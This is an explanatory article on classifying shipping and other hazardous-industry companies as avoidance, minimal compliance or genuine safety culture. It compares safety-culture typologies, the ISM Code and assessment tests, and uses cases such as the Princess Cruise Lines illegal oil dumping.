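# Classifying organisations by commitment to safety: avoidance, minimal compliance or genuine safety culture

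## What the three types are and where they come from

One classification sorts organisations that run hazardous operations, such as shipping companies, airlines and chemical plants, into three types by how they treat safety rules. Organisations of the *avoidance* type evade the rules where they can. Those of the *minimal compliance* type meet the rules as written and as inspectors check them, and consider that their whole duty. Those with a *genuine safety culture* look for hazards and reduce them whether or not a rule requires it or an inspector is watching. The classification is used mainly in merchant shipping, where many companies work under the same international rules but their safety standards differ greatly.

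A hypothetical fault on a cargo ship shows how the three types differ. Four days from port, the chief engineer finds that the emergency fire pump starts only on the third or fourth try, and he reports it to the office ashore.

Suppose the company is the avoidance type. The manager ashore tells him to log the weekly test as passed and to warm up the pump before anybody comes aboard in port, and nobody orders a spare part.

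A minimal compliance company gives the same report a number. The office looks up the requirement, sends the part, and files the paperwork once the engineer has fitted it. The pump starts and the record is accurate, but nobody asks how long the crew had been managing with a faulty pump, because the forms don't require that information.

A company with a genuine safety culture also repairs the pump. The manager then asks why months of weekly tests hadn't revealed the fault, and learns that the crew always ran them with the engine room warm. Although no rule requires it, she asks the crews of the five sister ships to try a cold start, and two of the pumps fail.

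An inspector who boards on arrival may well see a pump that starts in all three cases.

### Safety culture and safety climate

Histories of the term "safety culture" usually begin with the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, used the term in its report on the accident that year for the attitudes and habits of management and staff that lay behind the operators' errors. Other hazardous industries, including shipping, then adopted the term.

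"Safety culture" has a neutral sense and an approving one. The Finnish literature review *Transforming Maritime Safety Culture* (Lappalainen, 2008) quotes a neutral definition from a survey of the field by Wiegmann and colleagues: the attitudes, beliefs, perceptions and values that employees share about safety. In that sense every organisation has a safety culture, and the company with the falsified pump test has a bad one. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that writes the rules for shipping, uses the term as praise. For IMO, an organisation "with a safety culture" gives safety appropriate priority and manages it like any other part of the business. *Implementing an Effective Safety Culture* (2013), a leaflet from the International Chamber of Shipping, the shipowners' trade association, goes further and describes values and practices that keep risks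 as low as possible at all times. Below, "safety culture" on its own has the neutral sense, and "genuine safety culture" refers to the type.

A company that looks for hazards because accidents cost money can still belong to the genuine type. The Chamber tells managers that safety is enlightened self-interest, since insurance seldom covers all the losses from an accident and a ship under repair earns nothing.

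Safety climate is a narrower concept. It is what staff say about safety in their organisation at one moment, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Kristiansen (2005), in the ship safety textbook *Maritime Transportation*, reports Wiegmann and colleagues' view that climate is a snapshot of the culture at a particular place and time and shifts easily, while the underlying culture is stable and resists change. The two are hard to separate in practice. Kristiansen's own example of measuring safety *culture* uses a questionnaire, the usual tool for measuring climate, among train drivers in five branches of a Japanese railway company. Morale, motivation and attitudes to management differed markedly between branches. Anyone who assigns one type to a whole company has to assume that something steadier and more uniform underlies such answers.

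### Who controls a ship

The owner of a merchant ship often does not run it. A management company may hire the crew and operate and maintain the ship for the owner. The country that registers the ship, its flag state, is primarily responsible for controlling the ship's condition and the standards of its crew and management. A classification society checks technical standards for the insurers and carries out some of the flag state's controls. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) adopts the rules that all of them apply, but has no power to enforce those rules.

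The weak point of this arrangement is that the owner picks most of its own controllers. Kristiansen explains that owners get flags, classification and insurance from international markets, where standards and fees vary. An owner can register a ship in a country with which it has no other connection, a practice known as flagging out. Kristiansen concludes from a 1998 survey of owners' reasons that cheap labour and the cost and strictness of safety control seem to be key concerns. He adds that some registries show more interest in collecting fees than in exercising control.

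A foreign flag is still poor evidence of avoidance. Lappalainen reports that nearly half of the Finnish-owned fleet sailed under foreign flags in 2008, for reasons that included manning costs and taxes, and those ships belonged to companies of every safety standard.

Shipowners have financial reasons both to maintain safety and to neglect it. Charter rates for large oil tankers fell from about 80,000 dollars a day in the autumn of 2000 to about 10,000 within a year, when an owner needed roughly 22,000 to make a profit. In such a year, owners may be tempted to skip repairs. Kristiansen finds it a little naive to argue, as some people in the industry do, that only safe operators survive in the long run, because a substandard company may not plan to stay in business that long. He cites an OECD study which found that such companies compete on price and win a share of the trade.

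Port state control is the inspection of foreign ships by the country whose port they visit, and it counters owners who choose a flag for its leniency. Fourteen European countries agreed in 1982 to coordinate their inspections under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, which had 27 members by 2008, and other regions have similar agreements. Inspectors check visiting ships against international rules on safety, pollution and the crew's living and working conditions. They record each fault as a deficiency. If the faults are serious, they can order a detention, which bars the ship from sailing until the crew or the owner has fixed them. The owner can't choose who inspects the ship, except by keeping it away from that port.

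### From the bow door to the ISM Code

In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized because she had sailed with her bow door open. A crew member should have closed it, but according to the analysis that Lappalainen summarises, nobody noticed it was open because the company had described the crew's duties so poorly. Other fatal accidents followed in the same years, insurance claims soared, and the shipping community came to believe that human error caused most accidents and that a lack of organised safety management led to those errors. IMO produced the International Safety Management (ISM) Code in 1993.

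The *Estonia* sank a year later, in September 1994, so that disaster did not give rise to the Code, although accounts of the subject often pair the two ferries. Her bow visor, the hinged outer part of the bow, failed in heavy weather. Early explanations were technical, and in 1995 north-western European countries agreed on tougher design requirements for ferries with water on deck. The sinking also hastened the Code's application to ferries in Europe. Hannu Hänninen made the fullest argument about management in a doctoral thesis published in 2007. He showed that bow visors had failed on other ships before the *Estonia*, but the industry had no system for collecting such incidents, so companies could not learn from each other's near-disasters. He attributed this to a culture that tolerated near misses and neglected safety for profit.

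IMO added the Code to SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, in 1994, and it became mandatory in stages. It applied to roll-on roll-off passenger ferries between European Union ports from July 1996, to passenger ships, tankers and bulk carriers worldwide from July 1998, and to nearly all other ships of 500 gross tonnage or more from July 2002.

What it requires is a safety management system: the documented procedures, duties, reports and audits by which an organisation controls its hazards. The duty falls on "the Company", meaning the owner or whoever has taken over responsibility for the ship, so an owner who hires a manager cannot leave the duty hanging between them. The system must contain

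- a policy on safety and environmental protection;
- instructions for operating the ships safely and within the law;
- defined authority and lines of communication between ship and shore;
- procedures for reporting accidents and departures from the Code;
- emergency plans;
- internal audits and reviews.

The flag state, or a classification society acting for it, audits the company and the ships. A company that passes receives a Document of Compliance, and each ship receives a Safety Management Certificate.

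Read literally, the Code requires much more than minimal compliance. It adopts the cycle of planning, doing, checking and correcting from quality management, and its objectives include safeguards against all identified risks and continuous improvement of safety management skills. A company that sincerely followed every clause would be close to a genuine safety culture. This is why the definition of minimal compliance needs the words "as written *and checked*". Kristiansen notes that auditors work with general wording that is open to interpretation, and that they struggle to pin down a lack of real competence. In the audit scores he shows for a shipping operation within Exxon, the quality plan met its target in full, while personnel and the reporting and investigation of faults fell furthest short.

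Critics have complained about this gap for years. *The effectiveness of the ISM Code*, a qualitative study, reports recurring complaints that forms and checklists distract seafarers from working safely and that unscrupulous owners keep trading under ISM certificates. IMO has since commissioned its own review, the *Study on the effectiveness and effective implementation of the International Safety Management Code*, which drew on a workshop with owners, seafarers, classification societies and governments in Brisbane in July 2024. The ship manager Columbia Group, which has a stake in the matter, says in the trade press (IBJ's *Columbia*, 2025) that the study found inconsistent enforcement and weak oversight, and that IMO's safety committee has called for an overhaul of the guidelines.

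It is hard to tell whether the Code made ships safer. Lappalainen found no statistics that could isolate its effect. The Chamber's leaflet credits the Code with a significant fall in casualties, spills and deaths. By the leaflet's own figures, major oil spills averaged 25.2 a year in the 1970s, 9.3 in the 1980s, 7.8 in the 1990s and 3.1 in the 2000s. The number more than halved once the Code was in force, but the largest drop came before the Code existed.

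### An uncertain origin, and a similar scheme

It is unclear who first divided companies into the three types of evasion, compliance and safety culture, but several texts come close. Torkel Soma's doctoral thesis, *Blue-Chip or Sub-Standard?* (2004), contrasts the best shipping companies with the worst. *Creating a culture of safety*, a chapter of British government guidance, contrasts a culture of compliance with one of continual improvement, which match the upper two types, but it leaves out the lowest. The closest match in form is a set of three "cultures" that Kristiansen described in 2005 and the International Chamber of Shipping repeated in 2013, but these are stages in the history of regulation rather than types of company.

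In the earliest stage, the *culture of punishment*, authorities looked for someone to blame after an accident, often the last person in the chain of events, and trusted that fear of penalties would make others careful. The *culture of compliance* developed during the twentieth century as governments prescribed rules for ships, equipment and crews to deal with known dangers before they did harm. Serious accidents in the 1980s showed that obeying the rules was not always enough. The ISM Code then introduced a *culture of self-regulation*, in which companies set their own targets and organise safety themselves.

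The two texts have almost identical wording, which suggests that one was copied from the other or that both were based on an older source. Kristiansen's references include a possible source, the 1996 edition of the Chamber's guidelines on the Code. In any case, the stages did not originate in the leaflet.

These stages do not fully match the three types. The middle stage comes close to minimal compliance. The Chamber writes that adherence to external rules is no longer an end in itself, but a minimal compliance company still believes that it is. The lowest stage, punishment, does not match the lowest type, evasion, because authorities punish after an accident, while a company evades beforehand and can do so under any kind of regulation.

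Despite the resemblance, a company in the third stage, self-regulation, does not necessarily belong to the third type, genuine safety culture. The Chamber admits that shipping was compelled to adopt self-regulation, which since July 2002 has covered nearly every sizeable merchant ship. The owner with the falsified pump test was in the third stage and held two valid certificates, but did not have a genuine safety culture. The Chamber also warns in the same leaflet that some companies still lack a fully implemented safety culture.

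The stages also overlap in time. Kristiansen classes the United States Oil Pollution Act, which imposed heavy liability on shipowners, with the culture of punishment, although it was passed in 1990, shortly before the ISM Code. Both he and the Chamber hold that the three approaches have to coexist, because each still influences how companies behave. That fits an industry in which all three types of company operate at the same time. Penalties and detentions may be the only thing that changes an evader's behaviour, while a minimal compliance company will do roughly what the prescriptive rules spell out. Neither text links the approaches to the types of company in this way, so the link is a conjecture.

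Presenting the types as historical stages also implies progress from worse to better, which a set of types need not do. The sociologist Ron Westrum and the psychologist Patrick Hudson devised typologies for other industries, and Hudson's is explicitly a series of steps that organisations are supposed to move up. The history of shipping regulation cannot show that companies progress in this way, because the rules changed for everyone in 2002 and a company could have continued to evade them.

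## Choosing a set of types

An assessor can sort hazardous organisations by commitment to safety, into avoidance, minimal compliance and genuine safety culture. Other schemes are based on how organisations treat bad news, how far their safety management has developed, or why they break rules. The choice of scheme affects the verdict, because the same company can come out well in one and badly in another.

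### How an organisation treats bad news

Ron Westrum devised his typology in 1988 to compare how organisations process information, especially information that something is wrong. In his account, leaders shape this by what they reward and punish. The leaders of a *pathological* organisation care most about their own power, and people there hoard information or use it against rivals. The leaders of a *bureaucratic* organisation care about rules and departmental territory, and staff pass information through the standard channels even when those are too slow. The leaders of a *generative* organisation care about its mission, and staff pass information to whoever needs it by whatever route works.

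The best-known part of the typology concerns the person who brings bad news. Pathological organisations "shoot" the messenger, while generative ones train people to be messengers. Bureaucratic organisations *tolerate* messengers in the original table, which Hudson reprints in *Safety Management and Safety Culture*, but *neglect* them in the 2004 version, which Geraghty reproduces in *Westrum's Organisational Cultural Typologies*. An engineer who is neglected may wait months for the answer that a tolerated one would get.

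Westrum also listed six responses to a warning sign. An organisation can suppress the warning, isolate the person who gave it, or play down the problem in public. It can also repair the one fault it knows about, repair the same fault wherever it occurs, or investigate the cause. He associates suppression with pathological organisations, and investigating the cause or repairing the fault everywhere with generative ones. The example of the faulty fire pump fits this list well. The false log entry suppresses the warning, the spare part repairs one fault, and the cold starts on the sister ships test for the same fault elsewhere.

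One of his real examples is a Massachusetts hospital where, in 1999, a urologist noticed that biopsies had missed cancers in two patients. The hospital re-examined 279 prostate biopsies, found 20 wrong diagnoses, and announced that consultants would check about 6,000 more. It also reported the problem to the state and wrote to 88,000 patients.

However, the typology measures information flow, and safety only indirectly. Westrum concedes that good information flow helps an organisation reach whatever goals it has, and that safety may not be the most important of them. A shipping line whose staff share information freely to shorten port calls could count as generative even if its crews don't get enough sleep.

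### A ladder with five stages

Patrick Hudson, who worked with the oil company Shell, turned Westrum's three types into a maturity ladder, a typology made of successive stages. He renamed the bureaucratic type *calculative* and added a *reactive* stage below it and a *proactive* stage above it. Goncalves Filho and Waterson's review of 41 publications, *Maturity Models and Safety Culture*, explains that the extra stages allowed finer distinctions and used terms that people in the industry already knew.

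On Hudson's ladder, a pathological organisation worries about getting caught. A reactive one does a lot about safety after each accident. A calculative organisation has systems for managing hazards and justifies safety measures by risk calculations and cost-benefit analysis. Its safety record may be impressive, but outsiders can see that safety is an add-on. A proactive organisation works on the problems that remain despite its systems. In a generative organisation, safe working is part of everything people do.

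Hudson also observes that organisations above the pathological stage barely differ in their values, since all rate safety highly. They differ instead in their beliefs and working practices. An assessor therefore can't tell a reactive company from a generative one by a policy statement that puts safety first.

Dianne Parker, Matthew Lawrie and Hudson detailed the stages by interviewing 26 senior oil and gas executives. They asked the executives to describe how an organisation at each stage would handle aspects of safety such as audits, contractors and the question of who causes accidents. They turned the answers into a grid with a short description for each aspect at each stage. An employee can read across a row and pick the description that best fits their own organisation.

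The descriptions come from people with long experience of such companies. But the interviewers supplied the five stages in advance, so the interviews could not show whether there are five, or whether companies pass through them in that order. Executives may also see the lower stages differently from the people who work on the rigs. *Investigating employee perceptions of a framework of safety culture maturity* (Hudson, Parker and Lawrie, 2006) later turned the descriptions into questionnaire statements and found only partial support for five distinct levels.

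Other models divide the levels of commitment to safety differently. The DuPont Bradley Curve of 1995 has four stages: reactive, dependent, independent and interdependent. Researchers define even the lowest stage differently. Goncalves Filho and Waterson say that people at this stage put accidents down to luck, which is close to neglect. Curti, Gallo and colleagues, in *Safety culture maturity models in occupational safety and health*, say that the company leaves safety to a safety manager and focuses on compliance, which is closer to minimal compliance.

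Britain's Health and Safety Executive adopted a five-stage scale that Mark Fleming devised in 2001. Its stages run from "emerging" to "continually improving". Fleming meant it only for companies that already obeyed safety law and wanted to prevent accidents rather than just avoid prosecution, so it has no category for organisations that evade the law.

### Why companies break rules

In 1984 Robert Kagan and John Scholz, scholars of regulation who approached the problem from the enforcer's side, distinguished three explanations of why companies break the law, each with its own remedy. *Amoral calculators* break a rule when the expected penalty is smaller than the profit, so the regulator should act like a police officer and make violations expensive. *Political citizens* generally obey the law but resist rules they consider unreasonable, so the regulator should act like a politician, explaining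 the rule and sometimes adjusting it. *Incompetent organisations* mean to comply but fail through bad management, such as poor supervision or ignorance of the rules, so the regulator should act like a consultant.

Kagan and Scholz warned against treating all violators as the same type. If a regulator assumes that every company is an amoral calculator, it penalises some that need instruction instead and turns reasonable ones into opponents. Assuming that they are all incompetent leads it to advise companies that already know the rules.

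Their scheme explains violations, so it has no category for companies that do more than the law demands. Neil Gunningham, Kagan and Dorothy Thornton filled that gap in *Shades of Green* (2003), a study of 14 pulp and paper mills in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States. They graded the mills' environmental management by what managers said, what they did and how they explained it. The scale had five types:

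- *Environmental laggards* comply only to avoid serious penalties.
- *Reluctant compliers* do the minimum that regulators insist on.
- *Committed compliers* accept the legal requirements as their duty and meet them reliably.
- *Environmental strategists* go beyond the law because they expect it to pay.
- *True believers* go beyond it because they also think it right.

In a study of 14 mills, management style accounted for differences in pollution better than the country or state whose rules applied. So small a sample is suggestive at most, and the study covered pollution rather than accidents. Its grading is still useful for safety because it divides minimal compliance into reluctant and committed forms. A reluctant complier may start to evade the rules when inspections stop, which a committed complier is less likely to do.

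### Matching the schemes to the three types

The categories closest to the three types used here come from a survey of ships' crews in Australian waters. Andrei, Grech and colleagues, in *Assessing the determinants and consequences of safety culture in the maritime industry*, drew on Westrum and Hudson but reduced their categories to descriptions of three cultures: dysfunctional or reactive, compliance-oriented, and participative or generative. Crew members placed their own ship on a five-point scale between these descriptions for matters such as training, reporting and operational schedules.

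| Scheme and what it sorts by | Avoidance | Minimal compliance | Genuine safety culture | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westrum's typology: flow of information | Pathological | Bureaucratic | Generative | Good information flow may serve goals other than safety |
| Five-stage oil industry ladder: development of safety management | Pathological | Calculative | Proactive, generative | Reactive companies fit no type; calculative ones may do much more than the rules require |
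| DuPont Bradley Curve: who takes responsibility for safety | No equivalent | Dependent | Interdependent | No stage for deliberate evasion; "reactive" and "independent" fit no single type |
| Fleming's ladder: development of safety management | Excluded | Managing | Cooperating, continually improving | Covers only companies that already obey the law; "involving" falls between two types |
| Kagan and Scholz: reason for breaking rules | Amoral calculator | Political citizen, in part | No equivalent | Incompetent organisations fit no type; amoral calculators comply when penalties are high enough |
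| Pulp mill study: environmental management style | Laggard | Reluctant complier, committed complier | Strategist, true believer | Reluctant compliers may become evaders when enforcement weakens |
| Australian ship survey: crew's description of the ship | Dysfunctional or reactive | Compliance-oriented | Participative or generative | The lowest description merges evasion with acting only after accidents |

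The worst mismatch is the company that is willing but incompetent. Suppose a small owner has one overworked superintendent, who receives the engineer's report on the fire pump and orders the part at once. The part goes to the wrong port and nobody follows it up. The log truthfully records that the pump doesn't start, and the inspector who boards on arrival detains the ship.

This owner fits neither avoidance, because he hasn't evaded anything, nor minimal compliance, because he hasn't met the rules. His ship also does worse in the inspection than the avoidance company's ship, whose crew warmed up the pump and falsified the log. An assessor who judged by detentions alone would rank this honest owner below that company.

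It is better to record a company's competence separately than to add incompetence as a fourth type, because a company can both evade the rules and be bad at running ships. The three types then describe only how a company approaches safety. The superintendent's truthful log and prompt order are evidence of good faith, but they do not make the ship any safer. An assessor who reports only the owner's attitude would mislead anyone about to put cargo or crew aboard.

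Good faith also has limits. If the owner can afford a second superintendent but still employs only one after several similar failures, his incompetence begins to look deliberate.

### Kinds, stages and scores

The schemes also differ in how they classify organisations. Types can be *kinds*, each with its own way of working. Kagan and Scholz's categories are kinds, because an incompetent company differs from an amoral calculator in more than degree and needs different treatment. Types can also be *ordered stages*, each ranking above the last. A *continuous score* places every organisation on a scale instead of in a category.

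Maturity ladders combine two separate claims, that some types of organisation are better than others and that organisations develop from one type to the next. A four-star hotel is better than a two-star hotel, but it need not once have had two stars. Avoidance, minimal compliance and genuine safety culture can likewise be ranked without being stages that an organisation passes through.

Scores preserve differences that labels hide, but matching scores to types can be difficult. Geraghty, who writes about workplace culture, recommends a survey of six statements from research on software teams, such as "On my team, information is actively sought." Staff rate each statement from 1 to 5, and the average determines the organisation's type. An average close to zero suggests a pathological organisation, 2 to 3 a bureaucratic one, and 4 to 5 a generative one. However, the average cannot fall below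 1, and 3.5 does not correspond to any type.

Averaging can also assign an organisation a type that none of the answers describe. If staff give three statements a 5 and the other three a 1, the average is 3, which the scheme classes as bureaucratic. Such an organisation might welcome new ideas and share responsibilities but punish anybody who reports a failure, and an assessor would want to know about the punishment.

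A single label can also hide a mixture of types. Andrei and colleagues surveyed 1,026 seafarers, and about 80 per cent described a positive safety culture on their ship. Nearly as many reported careful compliance with procedures. But more than 40 per cent agreed that they sometimes just tick the boxes, and close to 20 per cent reported non-compliance, such as skipping procedures to get a job done. These groups must overlap, so one crew, or even one person, can have habits typical of all three types.

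An assessor with good access to a company can deal with this by recording a separate result for each aspect of safety, as the grid from the oil industry interviews allows. A company may have excellent audits and still ignore what its contractors report. Someone who sees only inspection records cannot produce such a profile, and is unlikely to be able to tell a proactive company from a generative one. That evidence can support about three types at most. Statistical tests are needed to determine whether real companies form distinct groups or spread evenly along a scale.

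### Do organisations climb in order?

Hudson argues that an organisation cannot go from reactive to proactive without passing through the calculative stage, because a proactive culture includes the management systems typical of a calculative one. He also thinks it "probably impossible" to go straight from pathological to calculative. Companies can slip back, and he finds that success makes this more likely, because the bureaucratic way of working is powerful and comfortable.

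The argument shows that a proactive company must have management systems, but not that it must first spend time with the systems and without the attitudes. A newly founded company could start with both. Hudson's own account of Shell supports this. Defining a safety management system for an existing business was hard, but in a new venture Shell defined the system first and ran the rest of the business from it. Such a venture need not have passed through a pathological or reactive stage.

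Some of Westrum's cases changed type faster than a ladder suggests. The destroyer USS *Benfold* became generative within a few months after Michael Abrashoff took command, and in 1999 it won an award as the most battle-ready ship in the US Pacific Fleet. The story relies heavily on Abrashoff's own account, and a single ship is easier to change than a company. Still, Westrum treats new leadership as a common cause of a change of type, and such a change need not pass through intermediate stages.

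The idea of a fixed sequence came into safety from other fields. Goncalves Filho and Waterson trace maturity models partly to a grid that Philip Crosby published in 1979 for quality management, in which companies progress from "uncertainty" through "awakening", "enlightenment" and "wisdom" to "certainty". Carnegie Mellon University adapted the grid for software development in 1986. Hudson based the movement between stages on a psychological model of how people give up smoking, alcohol and overeating. These origins don't discredit the ladder, but its designers borrowed the idea of successive stages rather than discovering it by following companies over time.

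Shell's history comes closest to such a test. According to Hudson, the company first regarded safety as each worker's problem, then adopted safety principles in the 1980s, and built formal management systems after the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform. Its rate of injuries causing time off work fell over the same period. But the fire also led governments to require such systems, so the rules were changing for the whole industry, just as they did in shipping. Hudson accepts that the injury figures do not prove that the management systems worked. In one company, a considerable part of the fall came from moving injured people to restricted duties, which kept their injuries out of the statistics.

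Selection is also a problem. *Implementing a safety culture in a major multi-national* (Hudson, 2007) reports that the oil company itself proposed the programme to develop an advanced safety culture. A company that volunteers for this is unlikely to be an evader, so we can learn little from its progress about how organisations leave the bottom of the ladder.

A description of a company on one date cannot show which stages it has passed through or which one comes next, so a proper test would assess many companies repeatedly over several years and count how many skipped a stage. The published research mostly has other aims. Goncalves Filho and Waterson found that most of the studies they reviewed described an organisation's safety culture and made little attempt to establish whether the results were reliable or valid. Curti and colleagues reviewed 17 newer studies and found much the same. Twelve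 of these developed new or adapted models, but only five of the twelve tested their models for reliability, and only two validated them. Evaluations of interventions were among the items most often missing.

Defenders of maturity models reply that they are practical tools. RSSB, Britain's rail safety body, justifies them in its *Safety Culture ToolKit* by saying that they helped organisations in other fields identify what they needed to do to improve. For that purpose, the next step only has to be sensible, and companies need not all take the same route. The designers of the oil industry grid did not originally intend it as an assessment tool either.

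This is a good defence of using a ladder inside a company, but it does not justify an outsider's prediction that a calculative company will become proactive if given time. On the present evidence, an assessor can rank the types but should not assume that companies will move up the ranking over time.

### Which scheme suits which user

Motives matter because the regulator has to choose a response. The inspector must have the fire pump repaired whoever owns the ship, but what should happen afterwards depends on why the pump was broken. Kagan and Scholz's scheme is the most useful here because it separates owners who need a penalty from those who need advice. Hudson likewise recommends legal control and threats for pathological organisations, and support and reminders of their own high standards for advanced ones. Motives are hard to see during a port visit, so the regulator can instead use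 the three types with a separate note on competence, provided that it revises the label when a company responds unexpectedly.

A customer, such as an oil company hiring a tanker, wants to know whether the ship will arrive without an accident, and has little reason to care whether a bad operator is dishonest or disorganised. It also has to compare many operators on limited evidence. Three ordered types and a separate judgement of competence suit this purpose, and a score may help to rank the operators that pass. A ladder may also be useful to the customer in a longer relationship. Hudson reports that large oil companies found it worthwhile to help their contractors develop safety management systems, and sometimes to help pay for them.

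A label is least useful to the organisation itself, because its managers need to know what to change. The detailed descriptions in the oil industry grid, or Westrum's questions about bad news, help them more with this than the label "minimal compliance". The classification also depends on candid answers, which staff can give more easily when the result isn't used for anything else. If customers start to demand the score before awarding a contract, everyone in the company has a reason to choose a description that is too favourable.

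## Drawing the boundaries between the types

Two assessors who accept the same definitions of avoidance, minimal compliance and genuine safety culture can still disagree about a particular company, because the definitions don't tell them which facts to collect. Three questions make the search more specific:

- What does the company do when a rule is expensive to follow and nobody is likely to notice a breach?
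- What does it do about a hazard that no rule covers?
- What happens to a person who reports a fact that managers would rather not hear?

A "rule" here means any requirement that someone outside the company checks and can enforce. This includes customers' conditions as well as the law.

### Expensive rules and invisible breaches

Nearly every company follows cheap rules, and follows expensive ones while an inspector is on board. The assessor therefore needs to look at duties that take time or money and that crews carry out far from land. Treating oily waste is a good example, because engine rooms produce it constantly and the cheapest way to get rid of it is to pump it into the sea. Observing hours of rest, which crews record themselves, is another.

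An avoidance company breaks a safety rule and records that it complied. A minimal compliance company follows the rule and keeps a true record, but uses every concession the wording allows. A company with a genuine safety culture also follows the rule, and openly asks the flag state for an exemption if the rule seems pointless.

Loopholes fall on the boundary. Suppose that a rule applies to ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, and an owner orders a ship of 499. He has escaped the rule without breaking it or hiding anything, so his conduct counts as minimal compliance. (Tax lawyers call this lawful manoeuvre "avoidance" and the unlawful kind "evasion". The avoidance type is the unlawful kind.)

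An assessor who counted only violations would give this owner a perfect score. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) simulates the problem with firms that choose among seven strategies, from exceeding the requirements to breaking them openly. The strategies differ in cost, hidden harm and use of loopholes. Firms also copy profitable competitors, and the model assumes they do this more readily when a computer could check the rules. A simulation can't show how common such firms are, but it illustrates why a clean record is weak evidence of anything above minimal compliance.

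### Hazards that no rule covers

The cruise ship *Costa Concordia* complied with every applicable SOLAS regulation when she left port on the evening she hit the rocks, killing 32 people. Drawing on the Italian investigation, Hanchrow (2017) concludes in *Safety Management Systems and the Challenges of Changing a Culture* that either the voyage departed significantly from company policy on safe planning, or the policy lacked the necessary detail. If the policy was at fault, the company had met the rules while leaving a serious hazard uncontrolled.

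Few hazards at sea are formally outside all rules, because the ISM Code covers all *identified* risks. But a company can limit that duty by identifying few risks, so the assessor should ask how hazards get onto the company's list. If every entry comes from a regulation or an inspector's finding, nobody in the company is looking for hazards.

A voluntary measure is evidence of a genuine safety culture only if the company acts before the hazard has hurt someone on its own ships, though it may well have learned of the hazard from an accident elsewhere. On the Staten Island Ferry in New York, the captain and assistant captain customarily stayed in separate pilothouses at opposite ends of the boat. In 2003 the assistant captain became incapacitated at the controls of the *Andrew J. Barberi* while the captain was at the other end. The ferry struck a pier and 11 people died. The city then adopted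 the ISM Code voluntarily and obtained its certificate in 2005, as Hanchrow recounts. This was more than the law required, but it is not evidence of a genuine safety culture by this test because it followed a disaster on the city's own ferry.

### People who report bad news

This question works only if the report was unwelcome. Any company can thank a sailor for pointing out a loose handrail, so the assessor should look for reports that delayed a ship, cost a lot of money or embarrassed a manager.

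A lack of safety reports is not a good sign, even if the company has never punished anybody for making them. *Spotlight on Safety* (2019) argues that maritime law has protected senior managers from the consequences of breaches as long as they can deny knowing about them. The ISM Code is meant to close this gap by requiring crews to report deficiencies to a "designated person ashore", but according to the same text, companies still tend to discourage reporting to preserve their managers' immunity.

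The International Chamber of Shipping advises companies to define in advance when they guarantee confidentiality and no disciplinary action to people who report, while still holding people responsible for unacceptable behaviour. An assessor can check whether a company has made such a promise and what happened to the last few people who relied on it.

| Question | Avoidance | Minimal compliance | Genuine safety culture |
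|---|---|---|---|
| An expensive rule, and a breach nobody is likely to see | Breaks the rule and falsifies or omits the record | Follows the wording, uses loopholes, keeps a true record | Follows the rule and its purpose; argues openly against a bad rule |
| A hazard that no rule covers | Ignores it, or hides it if it could delay the ship | Waits for a rule, an inspector's finding or an accident | Looks for it, acts before anyone is hurt, and checks other ships |
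| A person who reports an unwelcome fact | Silences or punishes the person, or destroys the evidence | Files the report and corrects the single fault | Protects the person, looks for the cause and reports back |

### When the answers differ

Many companies will give answers from more than one column. An average would hide the most important ones, so the assessor should apply these tests in order:

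1. The company is the avoidance type if its managers ordered, concealed or knowingly tolerated breaches that left people or the sea less protected. It is also the avoidance type if the same concealed breach of this kind occurred on several of its ships.
2. If neither is true and the company meets the rules, it has a genuine safety culture when the assessor can document both early action on uncovered hazards and protection for people who brought bad news. Two examples of each, from different ships or years, are a reasonable minimum.
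3. A company that meets the rules but fails one of these requirements is the minimal compliance type.
4. If the evidence needed for a test is missing, the assessor names the types that remain possible and leaves the choice open.

Concealment comes first because it spoils the rest of the evidence. A company that invents pump tests can also invent hazard reports.

One falsified record should not be enough to condemn a company, since that would penalise companies for having large fleets. Suppose each ship has a 2 per cent chance per year of somebody aboard falsifying a record, independently of the other ships. A company with five ships then has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one case in a year, and a company with a hundred ships about 87 per cent. The test is therefore whether managers were involved and whether the practice had spread. The episode counts in the company's favour if managers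 discover the falsified log, report it to the flag state and correct the cause.

The British guidance *Creating a culture of safety* allows an organisation to sit between two rungs of Hudson's ladder. Assessors can keep the same information by recording the three answers next to the type. A regulator or customer still gets one label to act on, and can see how close the decision was.

### Princess Cruise Lines

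In August 2013 a newly hired engineer on the cruise ship *Caribbean Princess* told the British authorities that the ship's engineers had used a "magic pipe" to discharge oily waste off the English coast. The pipe bypassed the equipment that separates oil from water and measures the oil left in the water. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Princess Cruise Lines To Pay Largest-Ever Criminal Penalty For Deliberate Vessel Pollution* (2016) summarises the prosecution that followed, including the facts the company admitted.

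The ship had discharged about 4,227 gallons (16,000 litres) some 23 miles from land, while the engineers ran clean seawater through the equipment to produce a digital record of a lawful discharge. It had been making illegal discharges since 2005, a year after it entered service. On the question about expensive rules and invisible breaches, an assessor is unlikely to find a clearer case of avoidance.

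The company did just as badly on reporting. The engineer left the ship at Southampton. Senior engineers removed the pipe and ordered the crew to lie, and some were still lying when the US Coast Guard examined the ship in New York. The chief engineer also held a sham investigation meeting in the engine control room. He held up a sign reading "LA is listening", because the room had a recording device and headquarters staff in Los Angeles might hear the conversation. In 2017 the judge awarded the engineer $1 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Line Ordered to Pay $40 Million for Illegal Dumping* (2017). The award came from the court, so it doesn't count in the company's favour.

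There is less evidence about hazards that no rule covered. Tanks for graywater, here waste water containing grease and food from the galley, overflowed into the bottom of the ship at least once a month because grease jammed the floats inside. Princess had no written procedure or training for cleaning up these spills. Pollution rules covered the resulting oily mixture, so this was mostly another breach, but it also shows that Princess left the cause of a recurring fault uncorrected for many years.

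The *Caribbean Princess* therefore fits the avoidance type. The company, Princess, is harder to classify, because the engineers hid a conversation from headquarters, presumably because they expected headquarters to object.

### Ship, fleet, company or group

It is usually best to judge the company as the ISM Code defines it, whether owner or manager, because it runs the safety management system and receives the reports from its ships. But it isn't always clear who is responsible, and in 2024 the expert panel that IMO commissioned to study the Code recommended strengthening and clarifying its provisions on company structure.

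A single ship is too small a unit for most purposes, because the crew's habits may depend on one captain or chief engineer, who could soon leave. A fleet can be too mixed. For example, a management company may run twelve ships for four owners, one of whom refuses to pay for spare parts. The assessor should then report the results for that owner's ships separately, and judge the manager by whether it keeps operating them in bad condition.

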